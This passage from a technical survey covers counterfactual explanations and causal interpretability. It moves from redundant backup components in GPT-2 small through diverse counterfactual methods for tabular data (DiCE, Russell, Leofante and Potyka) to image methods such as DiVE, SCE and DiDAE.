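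Mueller argues that testing components one at a time systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose two neurons feed a third whose activation cannot exceed 1, and either of them alone would raise it to 0.95. Removing one lowers the activation by at most 0.05, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Yet removing both would lower it to zero. Networks probably contain many redundant neurons, since engineers can often delete large parts of a network with little loss of performance.

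Mueller argues that a search can miss redundant causes even if effects in neural networks are a matter of degree and every redundant component has some measurable effect, because researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold. Mueller also doesn't accept missing a few causes for the sake of a quick search. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will keep missing the more redundant kinds.

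The best evidence comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". In 2023 Wang and colleagues traced this to a group of attention heads, components that move information between words. Three "name movers" copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads take over when those are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers reduces the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects of all these heads added together. Other researchers found similar self-repair after removing whole layers and called it the Hydra effect.

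Mueller says that removing single components in such cases would reveal the primary cause but not the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. If it compensates fully, as Billy's rock does, removing the primary component doesn't change the outcome, so single removals reveal neither cause.

These examples are all cases of preemption. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, which makes each of them detectable. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that overdetermination is ubiquitous in neural networks. But *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing three groups of attention heads in different combinations had nearly additive effects. A formula that added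 the groups' effects explained 57.2% of the variance in the results, and including every interaction between groups raised this only to 57.8%.

### Testing several components at once

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove how the effect of patching a set C of components relates to the effects of patching them one by one:

effect(C) = Σ effect(M) + Σ interaction(T)

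The first sum runs over the single components M in C, and the second runs over all subsets T that contain at least two components. For two components A and B, the interaction is effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B). It is positive when one backs up the other, negative when both are necessary, and zero when their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

Their measurements on GPT-2 small show how misleading the single effects can be. Patching one name mover in an otherwise intact run lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.29. But when they ran the model on a prompt with different names and restored only that head's original activation, the preference rose by 2.58. They also used the interactions to correct the earlier account of the backups. Three heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups had about the same effect whether or not the name movers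 were active, so they were not compensating for the name movers' absence. Another head did behave like a backup, since its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were inactive.

An exhaustive test has to cover every subset of components, and n components have 2ⁿ subsets. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing only pairs of heads would still take 10,296 interventions and would miss any effect that requires three.

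In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three small language models on two-step questions, for example from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, few enough to patch all 4,096 subsets. The patches copied the neurons' activations from a run on the first step alone, so that the model would answer "France" instead of "Paris". Patching all 12 neurons reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases, and patching 12 random neurons never did. A few neurons were often enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference.

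Those subsets are alternatives, just as the rejected applicant could either reduce debt or move to a favoured postcode. Each has an effect by itself, so they are not backups. A researcher who stopped after finding one would have a correct but incomplete explanation. Only about 1% of neuron pairs interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold. However, Yavuz chose neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, which tends to exclude dormant backups.

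Yavuz also found that the replacement value matters, as it does for Jane and Julie. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. The neurons had nearly the same activation for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

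### Cheaper ways to find redundant causes

Mueller recommends using more varied data and intervening in both directions, by activating a component where it is inactive as well as removing it where it is active. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why both directions are necessary. When a component needs all of its inputs (an AND gate), removing any one of them has an effect, but restoring one while the others are missing does not. When any one input is enough (an OR gate), the reverse is true. Their method therefore runs both tests on each connection, which adds little computation. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates it found almost always joined components with the same function, as we would expect of backups.

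The same approach works for the bank. Taking away the favoured postcode doesn't change the decision for the applicant with all three advantages, but giving that postcode to an applicant with none of the advantages secures the loan. To see the effect of income and debts, the developer has to start from an approved applicant without the favoured postcode, who would be rejected after losing either of the other two advantages. Counterfactuals for different people can reveal causes that single changes to one person's data would miss.

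Gong and colleagues' method starts from components a researcher has already found. It measures the effect of removing each remaining component, first in the intact model and then with the known components removed, and ranks the components by how much their effect has grown. They prove that some such comparison is necessary, because a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. For GPT-2 small, the method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of components. The method fails if the researcher starts from the wrong components. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, no better than chance.

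*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applies Halpern's idea of holding variables fixed to language models as well. The researchers patch some attention heads while holding later ones at their original activations, so that the later heads cannot compensate. Without this step, the backups in GPT-2 small appeared more important than the name movers, scoring 0.74 to the name movers' 0.14. Holding later heads fixed reversed the order, with the name movers at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60. Since nobody knows in advance which heads to hold fixed, the researchers average over many random choices.

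They also built a program that learns which sets of heads are worth testing, starting with large sets and shrinking them. This worked better than training on single heads in all three models they tried. With one setting per model, however, its results were almost the same as those of exact tests on single heads. Removing the heads it selected did 65% of the possible damage on average, compared with 64% for the heads selected by the exact tests. Holding later heads fixed made its results worse on two models and gave mixed results on the third. Interactions matter in some circuits, but a search that accounts for them does not yet find much better circuits on average.

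Some redundancy disappears if the intervention targets a whole feature instead of a single unit. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing one unit hardly changed a language model's predictions because training had spread each feature over many units. It recommends removing the feature's direction, the pattern of activation that these units share. Image counterfactuals do something similar when they add a whole beard, since changing one pixel would usually have no effect.

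### Chains of dependence that break

C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Mueller uses a standard example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but the hiker's survival did not depend on the boulder. Without it, the hiker would have survived anyway.

The boulder both creates a danger and triggers the response that averts it. An input feature can likewise set off two processes in a model that cancel each other out. Changing the feature leaves the decision unchanged, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the model ignores the feature. Changing the same feature in another input, for which only one of the processes operates, would reveal the dependence.

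In a neural network, a search that keeps only components affecting the final output can miss what activates those components. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found a component that helps continue numbered lists but had not found what activates it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that component's activation as the outcome and found that it depends on components that detect increasing sequences, which depend on components that detect individual numbers. But including every such dependence would make the explanation too long to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping only some.

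### When input features affect one another

Income and debt interact in the bank's model, and they may also be connected outside it, since someone who earns more can repay debts faster. Education also affects income. Counterfactual searches usually ignore such connections.

Wachter and colleagues defended this choice as suitable for finding mistakes in people's records, and the defence has a statistical basis. Suppose the errors in different entries are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, under which large errors are rare but not negligible. The probability of a set of errors eₖ is then proportional to

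exp(−Σₖ |eₖ| / bₖ)

where bₖ is the typical size of an error in feature k. The most probable set of errors that would explain a refusal is the one with the smallest sum, and if bₖ is proportional to the median absolute deviation, this is exactly the nearest counterfactual by their distance measure. They accepted that experts such as doctors choosing a treatment might need counterfactuals from a causal model.

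Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, reply that people also use counterfactuals as advice, and that good advice has to take causes into account. In their example, a bank approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance

reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the account, which gives a score of $200,000. The nearest counterfactual is a balance of $30,000, so the advice would be to save another $5,000.

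Now suppose people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects the balance. The applicant's current figures give U = $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500. If we keep U the same and raise the salary to $85,000, the balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the score reaches the threshold.

| | Salary | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
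| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Nearest counterfactual | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| After a raise of $10,000 | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

Under the causal model, the recommended action is therefore a raise of $10,000. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each deliberate change by the feature's range. By this measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as saving $5,000.

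A more diverse set of counterfactuals would not have led the applicant to this advice. Such a set might include a salary of $100,000 with the present balance, which would require two and a half times the necessary raise. It might even include a salary of $85,000 with a balance of $28,000, but the applicant would read that as two separate tasks. The applicant is missing a fact about how people save, which can't be learned by querying the bank's model.

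Following the nearest counterfactual works in this example but requires too large a change, and in other cases it can fail completely. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude. Higher ground is also cooler, so the yield may not improve. The researchers prove that, in general, changing only the features that differ in the counterfactual produces the predicted result only if those features do not affect any others.

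Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on the German credit dataset. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 rejected applicants, following the nearest counterfactuals would have taken 39% more effort than following their method's recommendations for one type of model, and 65% more for another. These figures depend on the causal model being correct. The researchers chose its structure themselves and estimated the strength of each effect from the same kind of data, and nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked.

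The two sides are largely talking about different uses, explanations and recommendations. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that these require different levels of causal knowledge. Wachter and colleagues' worry about the difficulty of building causal models still applies to recommendations. A review, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reports a proof that recommendations cannot be guaranteed to work unless the full causal model is known. A later method needs to know only which features affect which others, not how strongly, but its recommendations work only with high probability.

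## Experiments on tabular data

When developers can't get a complete list of explanations, they need a good selection of counterfactuals. Researchers have tested methods for selecting them mainly on tabular data, such as the bank's records, where each row describes a person and each column a feature.

### Searching for a whole set at once

The best-known method is DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), the program that Watson and colleagues and Ignatiev and colleagues used for comparison. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) present it in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. They extend Wachter and colleagues' search so that it chooses k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together:

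arg min over c₁, …, cₖ:  (1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The yloss term enforces validity, meaning that every cᵢ gets the desired decision y. It falls to zero once the model assigns that decision a probability of about 73%. A squared error would keep pushing the probability towards 100%, which would lead to larger changes than the applicant needs. The dist term has the same role as in the search for a single counterfactual.

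The determinant det(K) measures diversity. K is a matrix with one row and one column for each counterfactual, and its entries are

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

For two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, the diagonal entries are 1 and the other two are 1/(1 + d), so

det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + d)²

This is 0 when the counterfactuals coincide, 0.75 at d = 1 and about 0.94 at d = 3. It never reaches 1, so moving the counterfactuals further apart soon increases it very little.

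With three counterfactuals, the determinant also penalizes duplicates. It is 0.5 if all three are at distance 1 from each other, but 0 if two are identical, however far away the third is. The average distance can rank such sets the other way. If the third counterfactual is at distance 3 from two duplicates, the average is 2, compared with 1 for the evenly spaced set.

We can work out the loss for the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000. Suppose only income and debt can change, and their median absolute deviations are £10,000 and £1,500 as before. DiCE divides each change by that deviation and takes the mean over the features. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. If every counterfactual satisfies the validity term, three possible pairs compare as follows:

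| Pair of counterfactuals | Distance between them | Determinant | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income £45,000; income £45,010 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.374 |
| Income £45,000; income £65,000 | 1 | 0.750 | −0.125 |
| Income £45,000; debts £5,000 | 1.75 | 0.868 | −0.430 |

The pair in which one counterfactual changes income and the other changes debt has the lowest loss, as it should. But if the applicant's debt can't change, the pair with the lowest loss has incomes of £45,000 and £65,000. Someone who already knows that £45,000 is enough learns almost nothing from the higher figure.

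DiCE searches by gradient descent from random starting points, so it needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. A final step undoes small changes to numerical features if the model's decision on the counterfactual stays the same. This step does not cover categorical features such as occupation, so unnecessary changes to those can remain.

### Forbidding earlier changes

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) generates diverse counterfactuals by finding the nearest one, forbidding the changes it made, and searching again. If the first counterfactual raises a numerical feature, later ones cannot change that feature. If a new prohibition makes the problem unsolvable, the program drops that prohibition. The search ends when a counterfactual repeats.

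The method works for linear models, which add up weighted features. Wachter and colleagues' search has only one solution for these models, so restarting it from random points would give the same counterfactual each time.

A prohibition rules out uninformative pairs like incomes of £45,000 and £65,000, but it can also exclude combinations of changes. In the bank example, Russell's rule would return an income of £45,000 and a favoured postcode for someone who earns £20,000 and owes £9,000. It would never return an income of £25,000 together with debts of £5,000, because that changes income a second time.

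Russell tested the method on the law school data with the same five students as Wachter and colleagues, whose counterfactuals had revealed the dependence on race only for the two black students. Russell's sets also revealed it for two of the three white students, whose predicted grades would have fallen below average if they had been black. For one of them, the set contained a lower exam score, a lower grade average and a change of race. Russell used a different, linear model, so the results do not directly compare the two searches. But single counterfactuals tended to leave race unchanged because only 6% of the people in the data were black, which made the distance measure treat a change of race as a large change. This reason applies to both models.

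For the remaining white student, the set contained only a higher exam score. This student's prediction was already below average, and being black would have lowered it further, so no counterfactual could show the bias. A developer who checked only that student would have missed the bias even with a complete set.

Russell also generated sets for a 23-feature credit dataset from the scoring company FICO. Two similar applicants received similar sets, but the later counterfactuals were hard to use. For one applicant, the first counterfactual changed two features and the last changed eleven. Russell observes that the later ones also become less diverse, because the same few large changes bring the input almost to the decision boundary each time and only the minor changes vary. He therefore recommends showing customers only the first part of the list.

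### Results on four datasets

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on census records (Adult-Income), two sets of loan data (LendingClub and German-Credit) and records of people applying for bail (COMPAS). The datasets had between 5 and 20 features. The main models were small neural networks that predicted income, repayment, credit risk or reoffending with 66% to 82% accuracy.

Almost all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when the researchers asked for ten per input. Repeated searches from random starting points produced more duplicates and failures as the sets grew. On the bail data, neither these searches nor DiCE without its diversity term produced more than six valid, distinct counterfactuals for any input. On LendingClub, DiCE's sets of ten were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical features as those of the other methods. For linear models, DiCE's sets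 were also consistently more diverse than Russell's. These diversity scores measure the average distance between counterfactuals, which is similar to the determinant that DiCE optimises. They therefore show that DiCE's search works, but not that its sets are informative.

One set of counterfactuals concerned a bail applicant, an African American woman with ten earlier offences who was now charged with a felony. The model predicted that she would reoffend. In one counterfactual, changing only her race to Caucasian reversed the prediction. Another reduced her offences to zero and also changed her sex, so it does not show whether the change of sex was necessary.

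Mothilal and colleagues also measured how well someone could predict the model's other decisions from a set of counterfactuals. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of a person. It gives each new input the decision of the most similar example it has, and its only examples were the factual and the counterfactuals. They compared its predictions with the model's decisions on 1,000 random inputs from each of three ranges around the factual.

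They ran the same test on LIME, a popular explanation method that fits a linear model to 5,000 samples near the input. The score was F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the inputs that get the other decision and wrongly flags few others.

On the census data, sets of four counterfactuals scored 0.44 at the closest range, compared with 0.19 for LIME. On LendingClub, sets of ten scored lower than LIME at that range because they missed many of the inputs with the other decision. But 61% of the inputs they assigned to the other decision belonged there, compared with 19% for LIME. Scores rose quickly with the first few counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough for a reasonable picture of these datasets.

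The test gives little evidence that diversity itself helps. Except on LendingClub, DiCE's sets scored about the same as sets from random restarts or from DiCE without its diversity term. But DiCE could still fill large sets when the other methods ran out of distinct counterfactuals.

A nearest-neighbour score can also be high when the set hides an interaction. For the refusal at (1,0,0) in the simplified bank with eight kinds of applicant, the nearest-neighbour classifier gets five of the eight decisions right with only the counterfactual about debts. Adding the one about postcode raises this to seven. The classifier still wrongly approves the applicant with small debts and too low an income, which is the case that shows how income and debt depend on each other.

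### Features that importance scores rank low

Many developers use importance scores to look for flaws. These scores give each feature a number for its contribution to a decision. LIME uses the weights of its linear model. SHAP, the other widely used method, computes a feature's average contribution across all combinations of the other features.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, compare these scores with counterfactuals and illustrate the difference with a small model. It gives a positive decision if

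0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5

where both features range from 0 to 1. At the input (1,1), the sum is 0.55. Lowering x₁ to 0.88 brings it to 0.496, and lowering x₂ to 0.49 brings it to 0.499, so either change flips the decision. The methods score the two features as follows:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, compared with median values | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SHAP, compared with all training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
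| Share of DiCE's counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| The same share for Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.00 | 0.975 |

One version of SHAP gives x₂ no importance, although changing x₂ alone can reverse the decision. This version replaces a feature with its median, about 0.5 here. With x₁ at 1, the sum is 0.45 + 0.05, which just reaches the threshold, so the replacement does not change the decision. A developer who relied on that score would dismiss x₂ as irrelevant.

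With the counterfactual methods, a feature can get a high share just because the search makes unnecessary changes. At least 94% of DiCE's counterfactuals must have changed both features (0.975 + 0.967 − 1 = 0.942), although one change would have been enough. The shares also don't show that x₂ has to fall by more than four times as much as x₁.

In a stricter test, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues let the search change only one feature, chosen from those that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. They used 200 inputs from each of three datasets. On German-Credit, changing any one of the top three features produced fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often fewer than 30%. Letting the search change the other 17 features produced nearly all of them, but this comparison is uneven because a search over 17 features has many more ways to succeed.

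The reverse test, which holds the top-ranked feature fixed and lets the others change, is fairer. DiCE still found nearly every requested counterfactual on German-Credit and the census data, even in sets of eight. Keeping the top feature fixed did not guarantee the decision, and a developer who looked only at that feature would have missed other ways to change the outcome. LendingClub was a partial exception because the company's own loan grade summarises much of the other information about a borrower. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of inputs, and changing it alone was usually enough to obtain one counterfactual.

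The rankings diverged most on German-Credit. For 98% of inputs, the two features DiCE changed most often were the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant supports, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th out of 20. The correlation between DiCE's shares and either set of importance scores stayed below 0.25 and could become negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. But DiCE's shares also differed from those produced by Wachter and colleagues' search, so a feature's rank depends partly on how the search works.

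Russell's credit model shows that even exact weights can mislead. A missing external risk estimate had a positive weight, which suggests that lacking one helps an applicant. But for one rejected applicant, the only counterfactual was to replace the missing estimate with 72. The missing value added to the score, but a typical estimate would have added far more.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also studied a network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. Of its 222 features, 200 recorded complaints such as symptoms and nine were demographic. LIME gave most weight to the complaints, so a developer using LIME alone might have concluded that the model made little use of demographic details. DiCE's counterfactuals showed that changing these details could alter the prediction. SHAP also gave them weight, so counterfactuals were not the only way to discover their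 influence. This influence does not prove that the model is faulty, since some demographic details may be medically relevant.

### The cost in closeness and plausibility

Larger sets are harder to fill when there are many features. In the hospital example, DiCE returned 99% of the requested counterfactuals when the researchers asked for one per patient, 86% for four, and 68% for eight. It found all eight for only 53 of 200 patients.

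Diversity also pushes counterfactuals away from the original input. In Mothilal and colleagues' tests, DiCE's sets were further from the input than those of the methods without a diversity term. They note that users can adjust the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and that undoing small numerical changes afterwards brings the counterfactuals somewhat closer to the input but makes the sets less diverse.

Plausibility is a separate problem because nothing in DiCE's loss keeps a counterfactual on the data manifold. On the census data, nearly 80% of counterfactuals changed the person's education, and over a third of these were infeasible. Most of the infeasible ones gave the person a higher degree without increasing their age, and others took a degree away. Mothilal and colleagues let users state rules, for example that more education requires a higher age, and filter out counterfactuals that break them. This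 is much simpler than the causal models of Karimi and colleagues, but it only removes infeasible counterfactuals and doesn't find better ones.

A developer might want to keep some of the counterfactuals that the filter removes. A model that treats people with doctorates worse may have a flaw, even though nobody can give up a doctorate to get a loan. The developer has less reason to keep a counterfactual about a 15-year-old with a doctorate, because the model's response to it may be irrelevant to real applicants.

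### What counts as a different explanation

The incomes of £45,000 and £65,000 are far apart without giving different reasons. Laugel and colleagues help to explain how this can happen by sorting the definitions of diversity into three types:

- Diversity in criteria: the counterfactuals make different trade-offs between qualities such as closeness and realism. The bank might offer the smallest rise in income that works and a larger one that is more common among its customers.
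- Diversity in feature space: the counterfactuals lie far from one another, as in DiCE, or in different regions of the space.
- Diversity in actions: the counterfactuals require the person to do different things, such as earning more or paying off debt. Russell's method belongs here.

Laugel and colleagues review 33 methods, 24 of which aim for diversity in feature space, including one that also aims for diversity in criteria. They also distinguish methods that build diversity into the search from those that rely on chance, for instance by running a randomised search several times. Ten of the 33 rely on chance, so they may return near-duplicates.

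Laugel and colleagues argue that a user must be able to see how the counterfactuals differ. An applicant can easily compare two actions but can't see that one counterfactual lies in a denser part of the data than another. They conclude that applicants have no clear need for distance between counterfactuals in feature space, except as a stand-in for different actions. They make an exception for debugging, because scattered counterfactuals can show a developer where the decision boundary runs.

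That exception matters for finding flaws, but distance still isn't a good measure of how much a developer has learned. Two points on the boundary are useful if they show that different features can change the decision, or that the effect of one feature depends on another. The average distance between them measures neither. Mothilal and colleagues also report the number of features on which counterfactuals differ, which comes closer to measuring the first, but unnecessary changes increase that number too.

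### Similar people with different explanations

Two nearly identical applicants can receive very different counterfactuals. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) shows that this is unavoidable for some models if the method returns only the nearest counterfactual. Suppose a model approves values between −1 and 1 and rejects everything else. The nearest rejected value is just above 1 for an input of 0.01, but just below −1 for an input of −0.01. The inputs differ by 0.02 while the counterfactuals differ by about 2, and that gap doesn't shrink as the inputs approach 0 from opposite sides.

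Returning several counterfactuals solves this problem in principle. Let m(x) be the distance from x to its nearest counterfactual, and suppose the method returns every counterfactual within m(x) + ε. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ that get the same decision and are less than ε/2 apart, and let c be the nearest counterfactual to x₁. By the triangle inequality,

dist(x₂, c) ≤ dist(x₁, x₂) + m(x₁) ≤ 2 dist(x₁, x₂) + m(x₂) < m(x₂) + ε

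so c also belongs to the set for x₂. The guarantee covers only the nearest counterfactuals in full. Those at the outer edge of the set can disappear after a tiny change to the input. The full set may also be infinite, so Leofante and Potyka select a few members in four steps:

1. Sort the training examples that get the other decision by their distance from the input.
2. Keep the closest ones.
3. Go through these in order, and keep an example only if it lies in a sufficiently different direction from those already chosen.
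4. Move each chosen example straight towards the input until it almost reaches the decision boundary.

They compared this method with DiCE on neural networks trained on five datasets, with at most five counterfactuals per input. After generating a set, they changed the input slightly and generated another. The table gives the average distance from a counterfactual in one set to the nearest one in the other, along with three further measures, for the three datasets they report in most detail:

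| Dataset | Method | Change between sets | Distance from input | Diversity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Leofante and Potyka | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | DiCE | 0.18 | 1.06 | 0.77 | 75 |
| NO2 | Leofante and Potyka | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| NO2 | DiCE | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 129 |
| Online news | Leofante and Potyka | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Online news | DiCE | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.78 | 340 |

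Leofante and Potyka's sets changed less than half as much as DiCE's on two of the datasets and half as much on the third. They were also closer to the input and took far less time to compute. DiCE's sets were more diverse on two of the three datasets. But when Leofante and Potyka left out the fourth step, their sets were at least as diverse as DiCE's on all three and still closer to the input, so diversity alone does not explain why DiCE's sets were farther away.

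Because the method relies on training examples, it is less suited to finding shortcuts. A real example with the other decision usually differs from the input in many features, and moving along a straight line between the two shrinks all those differences without removing any. A shortcut in the training data will tend to change together with the relevant feature, so the developer can't tell which one changed the decision. DiCE varies features independently, which makes implausible combinations more likely but can also separate a shortcut from the feature it accompanies. Leofante and Potyka did not measure how many features their counterfactuals changed.

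### The state of the comparisons

Newer methods avoid a separate search for each person. In *DiCoFlex*, Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025) train a generative model to produce a whole set of counterfactuals in one pass. It trains on pairs that match each input with nearby examples that the classifier labels differently. A user can then ask for fewer changes or mark features that should stay fixed, without retraining the model. The researchers report that their method outperforms existing ones in validity, closeness, diversity and respect for such constraints.

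DiCoFlex needs only data that the classifier has already labelled, and it generates a set without querying the classifier. That makes it fast, but a developer still has to run each counterfactual through the classifier to confirm that the decision changes. Because DiCoFlex learns from neighbouring real examples, it may also have trouble separating a shortcut from the features that accompany it.

These methods are hard to rank from their separate papers. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *CEL* that studies use different data splits, models and definitions of the same measures, so an apparent improvement may come from the experimental set-up. They built a common benchmark with 18 datasets and 14 methods, including DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' search. It measures validity, closeness, the number of changed features and plausibility, but not diversity, so a method that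 returns five versions of the same explanation could score as well as one that returns five different ones.

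## Benchmarks on image and graph classifiers

In a table, each column is a factor that a search can change, hold fixed or forbid. Images have no such columns, and a smile or a beard spreads over thousands of pixels, which also depend on skin colour, lighting and age. Russell's rule against changing a feature twice would achieve little, because a search could fade the same smile again by changing slightly different pixels.

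A search for tiny changes can also end at an image that exploits a quirk of the classifier's weights, even when the search is restricted to the data manifold. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to the distance measure, which determines whether the search finds a meaningful change or an adversarial one. They measure distance with features from robust vision models. On three image datasets, their method outperformed existing ones and exposed failures that do not show up under standard measures.

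### DiVE, an early diverse method

An image method has to find factors before it can vary them. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) presents DiVE, which starts by training an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The first compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the image from that list. The training encourages each number to represent a single concept, such as hair colour.

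DiVE then searches for several changes ε₁, …, εₙ to this list at once. The search penalises changes that fail to produce the desired decision, alter the image too much or resemble one another. The penalty for resemblance is

√( Σ cos(εᵢ, εⱼ)² ), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

The cosine is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for changes at right angles and −1 for opposite changes. The penalty is therefore zero only if all the changes are at right angles to one another.

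Rodríguez and colleagues noticed that image methods tend to return trivial counterfactuals. For a smile classifier, these methods remove the smile, which is correct but doesn't help a developer find a flaw. To avoid this, one version of DiVE estimates how strongly each number in the list influences the classifier, groups the numbers that jointly influence it, and changes only one group in each counterfactual. If the smile belongs to one group, the counterfactuals for the other groups must change something else.

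The researchers tested this on a classifier that decides whether a face looks young. They counted a counterfactual as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's decision but not that of a separately trained network. In the version of DiVE with groups, 51% of counterfactuals were non-trivial, and in plain DiVE 44% were, compared with 5% and 19% for two earlier methods. When the researchers gave the better of those two an autoencoder like DiVE's, its share rose to 35%, so much of the improvement came from separating the factors, even without encouraging diversity.

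Another test used a smile classifier trained on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not. DiVE changed the person's apparent sex in 22% of the counterfactuals that added a smile and 36% of those that removed one. By the researchers' estimate of the classifier's bias, the figures should have been 75% and 67%. A developer would have seen that the classifier relied on sex, but would have underestimated how much.

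### How SCE builds a set

Later image methods mostly improved realism and dropped diversity. To get a second counterfactual from them, a developer has to rerun the search with different random numbers, which may not give a different result. In 2025, Bender and colleagues designed the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) to force the counterfactuals to differ.

Before the search, SCE trains a smoothed copy of the classifier to match the original on blended and deliberately disturbed images. This training and the copy's smoother activation functions make its output change gradually. Its gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, therefore reflects how the classifier behaves across many images more than a quirk at one point.

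Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Add noise to the current image and let a diffusion model remove it. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to turn noise into realistic images. SCE computes the smoothed copy's gradient through this process, which suppresses changes that would leave the data manifold, and moves the image a small step.
2. Apply the lock, which blocks any change that repeats an earlier counterfactual.
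3. Apply the sparsifier, which resets parts of the image to their original pixels so that only a few features change. A penalty on the total change has the same purpose.
4. Run the original classifier on the result. If the decision has changed, stop. Otherwise, start another round.

Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first counterfactual removes the bow tie. In the next search, the lock keeps the bow tie in place. Removing either the hat or the background would now change the decision, and the sparsifier ensures that SCE removes only one of them. SCE then groups similar changes across the dataset and ranks the groups, so a developer sees the strongest kind of change first.

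The earlier method ACE also resets pixels, but only once, after the search has finished. That can undo part of the change that altered the decision. SCE avoids this by resetting pixels in every round and checking the decision afterwards.

The lock works much like Russell's rule for tables and has the same drawback. Once a counterfactual has darkened the hair, no later one can darken it slightly and add a beard. Bender and colleagues want a diverse set to reveal such interdependent factors. However, SCE is better suited to showing two alternative ways to change a decision than to showing that two factors work in combination.

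### DiDAE and factors that overlap

The lock works largely on regions of the image, so it can separate a hat from the background but not two factors that occupy the same pixels. For example, a person's apparent sex affects the whole face, including the hair, and the stain in a microscope image tints all of the tissue. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) adds that SCE struggles to find more than two counterfactuals per image because it masks every region it has already changed.

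They proposed an alternative, DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder), in January 2026. The full version followed in October, when Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, tested it on six datasets. DiDAE relies on a foundation model, a network that somebody has already trained on a very broad collection of images. This model turns an image into a vector z. A dictionary supplies directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of these vectors, ideally one for each concept, and the coefficient cₖ measures how far the image lies along direction vₖ. A counterfactual takes one step along one direction:

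z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ) vₖ

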